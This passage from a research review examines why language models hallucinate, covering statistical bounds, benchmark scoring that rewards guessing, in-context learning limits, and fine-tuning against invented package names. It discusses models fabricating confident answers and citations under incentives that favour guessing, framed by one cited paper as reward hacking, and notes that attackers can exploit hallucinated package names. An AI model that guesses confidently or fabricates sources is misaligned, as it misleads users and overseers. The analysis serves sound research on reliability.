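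Their proof relates generating text to judging it. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training distribution $p$ contains no errors, so $p(\mathcal{E}) = 0$. The pre-trained model is another distribution, $\hat{p}$, and its error rate is the probability that it generates an error:

$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$$

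Now consider a classification test that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples come from $p$, and the right label for these is "valid". The other half are errors chosen uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can take this test if it accepts a text when $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of the test that it gets wrong. Then for any such $p$ and any model $\hat{p}$,

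$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|, \qquad \mathcal{A} = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid \hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|\}$$

So a model that can't distinguish valid texts from errors will also generate errors, at about twice the rate at which it misclassifies texts. The factor of 2 comes from the errors it classifies as valid. Each one makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much.

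The other kind of mistake is to reject valid texts. If $\delta$ is zero, the texts that the model rejects have the same total probability under $\hat{p}$ as under $p$. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ under $\hat{p}$, so the valid texts contribute at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ to that total, and errors make up the rest.

The term $\delta$ is a weak measure of miscalibration that compares how often the model generates texts in $\mathcal{A}$ with how often they occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the size of the derivative of the pre-training loss when one scales the probabilities of all texts in $\mathcal{A}$ up or down together. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a sufficiently flexible model should end pre-training with a small $\delta$.

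A second version of the theorem, which includes prompts, replaces $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. Suppose each prompt asks for a birthday that is not in the training data. It has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the new term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. Suppose also that the responses to these prompts in the training distribution are always dates, and that the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. Since $\delta$ is zero, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

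A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound, because the model gives all its probability to a response that the training distribution never gives to these prompts, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound is below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their example of a system that never hallucinates is a calculator joined to a database of questions and answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else. Fine-tuning can move a model toward saying "I don't know" when it has no answer, but this makes it a worse predictor of its pre-training data.

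### Facts that appear once

The best-known result in the paper concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. In this setting, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and abstaining also counts as valid. The singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model for which

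$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \epsilon_N, \qquad \epsilon_N = \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. The familiar claim that a singleton rate of 20% leads to hallucinations on at least 20% of birthdays leaves out the smaller terms. With a billion training examples, the bound is 18.9% minus $\delta$. With only 10,000 examples, $\epsilon_N$ alone is 90%, so the bound is useless. The paper also proves that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with

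$$\text{err} \leq \text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{M + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $M$ is the largest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. For a billion examples, this is just under 20%, so the lower bound is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

Even if a model memorises every fact that appears only once in its training data, the share of such facts helps estimate how many others it never saw. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly will be a new species is about a fifth. This estimate comes from Alan Turing. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, many of the facts people ask about are probably missing from it, and a calibrated model makes its errors on those.

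The theorem fits the everyday experience that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since most capitals appear many times in training data. It fits fabricated references less well. Most publications appear in several places, such as journals, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does.

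Kalai and colleagues call this kind of cause a poor model, and give the older example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. It can't predict whether "lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence is too far back. If both sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it has.

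### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

These theorems cover only pre-training, and developers do a lot afterwards to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues blame its persistence on how people score models. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever there is any chance of being right, so a model that maximises its expected score never abstains.

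A penalty for errors changes this. If each wrong answer costs 3 points, guessing earns

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

points on average, and abstaining is better. In general, with a penalty of $L$ points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. This is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Most popular tests have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten that are influential leaderboards or appear on them, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, may give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 and a fair answer that contains hallucinations 5 or 6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four other well-known tests, but adds that guessing on a test with open answers helps only if the model has some idea of the answer, whereas even a blind guess on a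 multiple-choice test has a real chance of being right.

Developers use these scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release. A change that makes a model more reliable can therefore make it look worse. The *Nature* version demonstrates this with a consistency check on SimpleQA. A model answered each question twice, then gave its first answer if it judged that the two agreed and abstained otherwise.

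| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Score with 1-point penalty, without check | Score with 1-point penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score under the penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

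Kalai and colleagues don't think that more hallucination tests will solve the problem, because the existing tests outweigh them. They want existing tests to include the scoring in each question, which they call an open rubric. When they did this, the consistency check improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. For the zero penalty, they changed the check to pick the better of the two answers. But stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

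This experiment shows that the choice of score can make a useful change look harmful. It doesn't show that leaderboards cause models to guess, since nobody compared models trained under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues also concede that open rubrics are somewhat artificial, because people who use chatbots rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be for them.

### Objections to the statistical view

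*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) examines the assumptions behind an earlier version of the result on facts seen once, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. Turing's estimate only implies that unseen statements are common. To conclude that a new statement is probably false, one must also assume that true statements are sparse and follow no useful pattern. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum that nobody has written down before. The result therefore has little bearing on untrained tasks that follow a rule.

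*Innovation* (2026) points out another limit of the 2024 result. The error term in its bound grows with the size of the training data, so the bound becomes vacuous with enough data. This might suggest that a large enough corpus could prevent hallucination. The 2025 theorem doesn't have this weakness, because its corresponding term shrinks as the data grow. *Innovation* also proves a stronger result about when calibrated models must hallucinate, along with new lower bounds on how often they do.

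*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a different complaint, that Kalai and colleagues include two causes of fabricated references in their theory but don't separate them empirically. A model may fabricate a reference because it can't recall the real one or because training rewarded it for answering. The paper compares questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs between them. The paper describes this work as a complement to the theory rather than a correction.

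*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes the most direct attack, arguing that better scoring can't solve the problem because the architecture causes it. On this account, a language model represents how words go together and has no mechanism for detecting that an answer lacks a basis in fact. Even if tests reward abstention, the model can't determine when to abstain and can only learn that certain kinds of prompt usually precede "I don't know".

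This is too strong. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions with and without an instruction to always make its best guess. Without the instruction, the model declined 63.2% of questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. With it, the model declined 1.5%, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong. So about 43% of its answers were right when it could decline questions, compared with 22% when it was told to guess. The two figures would have been about the same if it had declined at random. The model evidently had some indication of which answers were likely to be wrong, though this may have been only a statistical pattern, and more than half of the answers it chose to give were still wrong.

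### Where the views agree and where they part

All three explanations can apply to the same wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot invents a date of birth. The real date may have been missing from its pre-training data. SFT on other people's birthdays may have taught it to answer such questions with a date. Its developers may also have chosen this chatbot over a more cautious version because it scored higher on accuracy.

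Kalai and colleagues accept much of the missing-coverage view. They list OOD prompts among the causes of error, and their result on arbitrary facts in effect measures missing coverage. But they don't think filling gaps can be a complete cure. They argue that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are impossible to answer, however large the model and however good its search tools.

The learned-guessing view is also close to the scoring argument. Both hold that training rewards answers given without knowledge, although Schulman and Goldberg blame the target answers in SFT, while Kalai and colleagues blame the way people evaluate the finished model. Neither is an argument against fine-tuning in general. The views differ most in what they imply about particular uses of it, and they make different predictions on five questions:

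1. Can a prompt teach a model a task it was not trained on? If missing training is the cause of failure, examples in a prompt should help only when they call up something the model has already learned. The statistical view is less restrictive, because the examples may contain enough information to work out the rule.

2. Does training on a task reduce hallucination on that task? The missing-coverage view predicts that it will. Goldberg would expect this for summaries and translations but not for questions that depend on facts the model lacks. Kalai and colleagues' theory allows for large gains if the task has a learnable pattern, and for very little improvement on arbitrary facts that the new data omit.

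3. Can fine-tuning add missing facts without damaging known ones? On the missing-coverage view, each correct fact leaves one less gap to fill with inventions. On the learned-guessing view, unknown facts are the most dangerous thing to put in an SFT dataset, even if they are all true.

4. Does the improvement carry over to other tasks? Filling a gap in one domain shouldn't do much for another. A habit might spread much further, whether it is a habit of guessing or of caution.

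5. Can fine-tuning teach a model to say it does not know? Schulman and Goldberg expect SFT to supply the words and reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use them. Kalai and colleagues expect abstention to last only if the tests that developers care about stop penalising it. *Incentives or Ontology?* predicts that a model will learn which kinds of question to decline, without being able to tell which answers it lacks.

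## Can a prompt teach a model a task it was not trained on?

Adding a few examples to a prompt is usually the easiest way to improve a model's answers. Brown and colleagues left open whether these examples teach a model a new task or only help it recognise one it has already learned. The answer affects how far prompting can prevent hallucination. A model that can only recognise tasks will respond to an untrained one by doing the most similar trained task, and the output will look normal. Fine-tuning may be unnecessary if the model can work out a new rule from the examples.

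### In-context learning as task inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known account of recognition. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, and the same inference can pick out what the examples in a prompt have in common. For example, when a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". The prompt is unlike the training text because ordinary biographies don't jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi, but many biographies do give a name and then a nationality.

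Xie and colleagues call this common factor a concept. If we treat each concept as a task $t$, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(y \mid t, \text{prompt})\, p(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

and Bayes' rule gives the weight on each task:

$$p(t \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid t)\, p(t)}{\sum_{t'} p(\text{prompt} \mid t')\, p(t')}$$

Here $p(t)$ is how common task $t$ was in training, and $p(\text{prompt} \mid t)$ is how probable the prompt would be if $t$ were the task. The answer is an average over the tasks the model was trained on, weighted by how common each one was and how well it fits the prompt. Fine-tuning can shift these weights by raising $p(t)$ for some tasks.

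Xie and colleagues proved that nearly all the weight goes to the right task as the number of examples grows, provided the examples reveal more about the task than the prompt's odd format obscures. But the proof also assumes that the model was trained on the right task.

Without that assumption, the same formula produces confident mistakes. Suppose a model has learned to score two card games, rummy and cribbage, which were equally common in its training data. A user gives it some scored hands from a family's invented game. Neither set of rules fits. Allowing for scoring errors, the hands would have a probability of 0.02 under rummy and 0.0002 under cribbage. The weight on rummy is

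$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.0002} \approx 0.99$$

If the rules of rummy make one score 95% probable for the next hand, the model gives that score at least 94%. The family's real rules might fit the examples far better than either game's, but the model gives them no weight because their prior probability is zero.

The two low likelihoods are a sign that neither game fits, but the formula loses this information when it divides by their sum, because only their ratio affects the result. More examples can make the error worse. If the next few hands also favour rummy by a factor of 100, its weight rises to 99.99%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that, under distribution shift, examples help if they identify the right mechanism but can amplify the wrong cue if they are misleading or too narrow.

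Xie and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt uses a concept that isn't in the training data. They trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts, each with its own probabilities for what comes next. The models completed new prompts from these concepts more accurately as the number of examples in the prompt rose. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five random new concepts. The researchers had generated the training data themselves, so they could be sure it didn't contain the new concepts, whereas nobody can establish this for a model trained on the web.

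The same small models reproduced some oddities of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and accuracy was sometimes higher with no examples in the prompt than with a few. A later paper, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), extends the Bayesian account from these toy settings to large language models.

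### Choosing among trained functions

Training data is easier to control when it consists of mathematical functions rather than text. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on sequences of numbers. Each sequence listed inputs to a function $f$, each followed by its value ($x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \ldots$), and the model had to predict each value from its input and the earlier pairs. A sequence is a prompt with worked examples, and $f$ is the task.

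In one experiment, half of the training sequences came from linear functions that used all 20 input variables, and half from linear functions that used only two. After 16 examples of a new function, the model predicted about as well as models trained on just one of these families, so having to infer the family from the prompt barely reduced its accuracy. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that a single transformer can also switch between statistical methods. It predicted a number or a category depending on the examples, without any instruction.

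But choosing well among trained families doesn't imply being able to combine them. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained another model on straight lines and sinusoids, which it could continue accurately. They then gave it examples from a blend of the two:

$$f(x) = w \cdot ax + (1 - w) \cdot b\cos(2\pi\omega x)$$

The predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave dominated, but erratic and only loosely related to the examples when both contributed substantially. The training data had included lines and waves, but never their sum. The Bayesian formula does not help here, because neither a pure line nor a pure wave could have produced the examples. With noise-free data, both likelihoods are zero, so the weights are undefined.

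The researchers also varied how rare a task was. The frequency $\omega$ averaged 1 in training, and only about 100 of a billion training examples had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model performed adequately on fairly rare frequencies, but its performance deteriorated sharply as they became effectively absent from the training data.

Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the training data than on any general ability to extrapolate. They are cautious about applying this to language models, because their transformer took raw numbers as input, and a version they tried to train with tokens barely learned. It is also unclear what would count as a blend of two tasks in ordinary language.

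### The best fit from the wrong family

A model might fail more predictably on an unfamiliar function. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of GPT-2 from scratch, one each on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks. They tested each copy on the other two kinds of function and compared its predictions with those of a model from its own training family, fitted directly to the examples in the prompt. For instance, they compared the linear GPT-2's predictions for a quadratic function with those of a fitted linear model.

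Given enough examples, each GPT-2's error came close to that of the fitted model. The linear and quadratic versions' error on unfamiliar functions also spiked when the prompt contained exactly 20 examples. Linear regression is known to have the same spike when there are as many examples as input variables, of which there were 20 here. So the models seem to have applied their usual method to data it didn't suit.

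A model that can only fit linear functions gains almost nothing from the inputs of a quadratic function, however many examples it has. The inputs in these experiments were symmetrical around zero, so the best straight line through a squared input is flat. Wang and colleagues also found that training on more linear functions, up to a million, did not improve performance on quadratic functions or neural networks.

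They then trained a GPT-2 on all three families and tested it on four new kinds of function, including cubics and square roots. The specialist trained on neural networks did best in every case, and the GPT-2's error was similar to that specialist's. Wang and colleagues call this a low-test-error preference, a slightly misleading name because the error is measured on the examples in the prompt. The model tends towards the trained function with the smallest error on those examples, even if all the trained functions do badly.

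Their theory covers a model trained on a mixture of linear tasks. If task $\alpha$ made up a share $\pi_\alpha$ of the training data and has weight $\tilde{\pi}_\alpha$ after the model has read the prompt, then for any two tasks

$$\frac{\tilde{\pi}_\alpha}{\tilde{\pi}_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta} \exp(\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w)$$

The term $\Psi_\mu$ favours the task whose training inputs were more like those in the prompt, and $\Psi_w$ favours the task with the smaller error on the examples. As in the card game, both terms only compare the tasks with each other.

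The experiments support this preference better than the proof does. One of the theorem's assumptions, which Wang and colleagues describe as mild, requires the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $x_i x_i^\top$ to be at least 1 for every example. This matrix has rank one, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever the input has more than one dimension. Read literally, the assumption rules out the three-dimensional inputs that the paper uses to check the theorem. The simulations still showed the predicted pattern, with larger weights on tasks that had smaller errors.

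A test on natural language also fits. Researchers wrote sentences that could be classified by sentiment, subject or continent, and replaced the labels with meaningless strings. For example, "RqF" meant positive in a prompt that classified by sentiment and Asia in one that classified by continent. The language model used the right criterion more often as the number of examples grew. All three criteria would have been familiar, so the examples only had to show which one to use.

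### New labels and new rules

A language model can learn from examples in its prompt to label good reviews "foo" and bad ones "bar", a pairing that was probably not in its training data. Some people cite this kind of classification with meaningless labels as proof that prompts can teach new tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that the task is less novel than it looks, because a model can find an earlier review with a similar sentiment and copy its label. Both judging sentiment and copying from earlier in a text are familiar from training.

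An experiment tested this explanation with functions in which the model had to compute a value and then give the label that went with it. If training included a wide enough range of labels, the model could use labels it had never seen. But when the underlying linear function was replaced with a quadratic one, the model performed poorly, even though the prompt contained the correct label to copy. A wider range of training labels did not help. So a model that can use new labels for a familiar distinction can still be unable to learn a new distinction.

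The paper also reports two tests on Llama-3-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. In the first, the model had to produce an answer with its letters reversed. If the task was to translate English into French, the right response to "house" would be "nosiam", which is "maison" backwards. Llama more often reversed the word in the question, which here would give "esuoh". The same happened with antonyms, capital cities and translation into German. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, since writing a word backwards is a more common exercise than translating it and reversing the result. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that Llama reversed the question because doing so takes one step instead of two.

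The other test used a rule that was almost certainly not in Llama's training data. Language models represent each token as a list of numbers, which for Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries. The researchers took the first 30 entries for each of 1,000 words, multiplied them by a random matrix and used the result to assign the word to one of ten classes. The prompt gave Llama examples of words with their classes, followed by another word to classify. Its accuracy was close to 10%, the level of random guessing. Llama did far better when the prompt repeated the same ten pairs many times and it only had to look up the right one.

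Llama could have failed because the rule was too hard rather than because it was unfamiliar, so Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 on this kind of rule, and it learned to do the task well. That makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though the control was an easier problem because its word representations had only 20 entries. The rule is also very artificial. It depends on internal numbers that have no agreed meaning, and a person who saw only the words could not find it. Llama's failure shows that a prompt can't teach a model every rule that further training could. It is weaker evidence about rules that people can put into words, such as those of a card game.

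### When training is varied enough

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that a model can sometimes go beyond its trained tasks, contrary to what the account so far implies. Their tasks were linear functions $y = w^\top x$ with ten input variables. They kept the length of $w$ fixed, so each task was a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They trained the model only on tasks within an angle $\phi$ of a chosen pole, then tested it on tasks all over the sphere, up to 175° from the pole.

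When $\phi$ was below about 120°, the model predicted well for new tasks from the training region and worse outside it. Above that angle, it did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where it had never trained. It seemed to have learned a method that works for any linear function, rather than one that depends on where its training tasks were. Its accuracy was similar to that of ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line. The threshold was the same with fewer input variables and with shallower models, but adding noise to the data raised it to about 135°.

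This contradicts the strict version of task inference. A perfect Bayesian reasoner trained only on part of the sphere would give zero probability to the rest, so its best guess would never leave the training region. The transformers did better outside that region because they weren't perfect Bayesians. Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior would reproduce the transformers' behaviour.

Training on a broader range of tasks had a drawback. When the prompt contained only a few examples, models trained on a narrow region beat least squares on tasks from that region, because their strong priors made up for the missing data. A model trained on very few distinct tasks could also fail on new tasks, even ones from its own region.

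The generalisation is more limited than the angle suggests. A cap that extends 120° from the pole covers 75% of an ordinary three-dimensional sphere but about 94% of a ten-dimensional one, so in the main experiment the model generalised to a region that contained about 6% of possible tasks. These tasks also had the same form as the trained ones and differed only in their coefficients. Goddard and colleagues saw similar transitions with classification and small neural networks, but the form of the task also stayed the same between training and testing in those experiments.

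This largely reconciles Goddard and colleagues' findings with the earlier ones. They point out that Yadlowsky and colleagues tested a harder shift, in which the kind of relationship between inputs and outputs changed, and that varied training didn't prevent those models from failing. A prompt can therefore convey new settings for a familiar kind of rule if training covered enough settings. The evidence that it can convey a new kind of rule to a small model is much weaker.

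How the model handles the family's card game depends heavily on what it learned from other games. If it learned a general procedure for reading and applying rules, it can use that procedure on the invented game, rather than the scoring of the most similar game it knows, which it will use if it learned only each game's scoring separately.

### Larger models and unfamiliar games

Large language models have been trained on far more kinds of task than any of these small transformers, so they may have many such general procedures, but the evidence as of early 2026 was discouraging. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge, and the prompt supplies all of that knowledge. The best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) examined the internal states of open models given prompts that defined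 new meanings. The internal states encoded these meanings, but the models struggled to use them, and even the strongest reasoning models in the study were unreliable at a related task. So a model may extract the relevant structure from a prompt and still fail to use it when answering.

These results no longer reflect what models can do, and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, shows how fast that changed. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, says on its *Leaderboard* that the aim is to test whether agents can adapt to novel environments. The model sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. The scoring compares the number of actions the model takes with the number that people need on a first attempt.

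*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best official score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from 0.51% at its launch in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's July score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Much of the trouble came from the testing software. The score tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and condense its growing history. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

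Zeng and colleagues went further without changing any weights. Their software had the model write the suspected rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached about 99%. The researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher setting or with a stronger model and kept the better result. This inflates the totals a little, but reruns alone can't explain a gain of that size.

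Newer models need less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software. With software adapted to OpenAI's system, it scored 99.9%, according to an October 2026 article by the news site EconoTimes. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a similar adaptation.

These results are strong evidence that models can do more than repeat the tasks in their training data. The small-model experiments suggest that a prompt that fits no trained task can lead the model to perform the nearest one. They don't establish a limit on what a large model can work out from its context.

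The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a new rule doesn't always require a new procedure. The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game may be unlike anything in the training data, but writing a program, comparing its output with observations and correcting it are familiar tasks. Developers may also have trained their later models on similar games once the benchmark was public. That could explain some of the rise between March and September, but not the improvement that Zeng and colleagues obtained from models already on the market.

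Solving an open problem in mathematics shows that a model can reach an answer it was never given, but not that it can learn an unfamiliar kind of task. No training data contained a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, so the model can't have recalled one. Proving theorems, though, is a common task in the training data of any recent model.

All this favours the statistical view over the simplest form of the missing-coverage view. If the context contains enough information to determine the rule, and the model has a procedure for extracting it, the rule itself needn't have been in the training data. An unknown birthday can't be worked out this way. The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that, in the card game, it would help to have the model write down the scoring rules and check them against the example hands before it scores a new one. This explicit check would expose a poor fit, which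 cancelled out of the formula in the Bayesian example.

### Reliability on easy variants

A model that can work out the rules of a strange game may still misread a simple question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture or putting words in order. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, wording or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, without search or other tools.

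Kelly and colleagues report the usual accuracy on a single try, along with a much stricter measure. For a question that a model gets right $c$ times out of six, the probability that four randomly chosen tries are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

Multiplying this over the four questions gives the family's score, the probability that all 16 answers are correct. If a model makes just one error in its 24 answers to a family, the score falls from 100% to 33%.

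| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The stricter scores are lower, but not as low as they would be if errors were random. If Claude Fable 5.2's errors were independent, its accuracy of 93.4% would give it a perfect set of 16 answers only about a third of the time, but its errors cluster on particular questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

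The clusters are surprisingly narrow. When one of the 12 best models failed on a family of four questions, it mostly failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. Models from different companies often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three questions together had only 11 wrong answers. If the models had lacked the underlying skill, they should have failed on the whole family.

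About 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, and had little to do with choosing the wrong task. More reasoning barely reduced these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

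In about 8% of wrong answers, however, the model answered a more familiar question than the one it was asked. It might give the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed, or accept a false premise. Task inference predicts this error when a prompt closely resembles a common task except for one important detail. Such answers are also typical hallucinations, because they read well and would be correct for the usual version. They made up less than 1% of all answers in the study. The 8% is approximate, because another language model judged the errors and saw only one failed answer for each model and question.

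The exam probably overstates how often current models fail on easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. It is also unclear how people would do on the stricter measure, because nobody asked them to repeat a question or try its variants. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the single-try accuracy of the best models.

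The single-question failures are the most awkward finding for anyone who relies on prompts. A developer might test a prompt several times and get the right answer every time, but the model may still fail consistently when a user changes a name or moves an object in the picture.

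## Does training on a task reduce hallucination on that task?

Studies of software packages, medical summaries and code completion have compared models with and without fine-tuning. Most found that tuning reduced hallucinations on the task the model was tuned for, in some cases by more than 80%. But in one study tuning nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, because the training answers contained details that the source didn't support. In another, the tuned model solved only half as many programming problems as it had before tuning.

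### Invented software packages

Programmers use packages, which are bundles of ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI for Python. When language models write code, they sometimes refer to packages that don't exist. An attacker can then publish malicious code under an invented name. These hallucinations are also convenient to study because a program can check every name against the registry's list.

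*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2025) gave 16 models coding problems and asked which packages each would need. Of the 2.23 million names the models produced, 19.7% were not in the package registries. Hallucination rates were about 10% higher for packages and questions from the most recent year, which fits the view that gaps in training coverage are part of the cause.

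The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. They collected the package lists from the first experiment, filtered out the hallucinations, and used the remaining 560,000 answers for supervised fine-tuning. For comparison, they tried two methods that don't change the weights. For retrieval, they added five statements about relevant real packages to the prompt. For self-refinement, they asked the model whether its packages existed and had it try again if it answered no.

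| Share of package names that don't exist | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Self-refinement | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| SFT | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three together | 2.40% | 9.32% |

After SFT, DeepSeek Coder hallucinated less often than GPT-4 Turbo, which had the lowest rate of the original 16 models at 3.59%. But the tuned model was much worse at programming. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short problems with automatic tests, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's score fell from 19.6% to 16.4%.

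The likely reason is catastrophic forgetting. The target answers were lists of package names, so the models trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of listing packages and none of writing code. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested the released versions of the tuned models and found that they often ignored instructions about output format. It also reports larger drops on HumanEval, from 72.6% to 45.7% for DeepSeek Coder and from 18.3% to 4.3% for CodeLlama.

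### Blocking invented names and unlearning them

PackMonitor prevents invented packages without any training. It detects when the model writes `pip install`, the command that downloads a Python package. Before each token of the package name, it checks which tokens could still lead to one of the 706,618 names on PyPI and sets the probability of all others to zero. The model can end the name only once it matches a full PyPI name. For example, a model might try to install "google-protobuf" because Python programs import a module called `google.protobuf`. No package is called "google-protobuf", so PackMonitor would force the model to write a different name.

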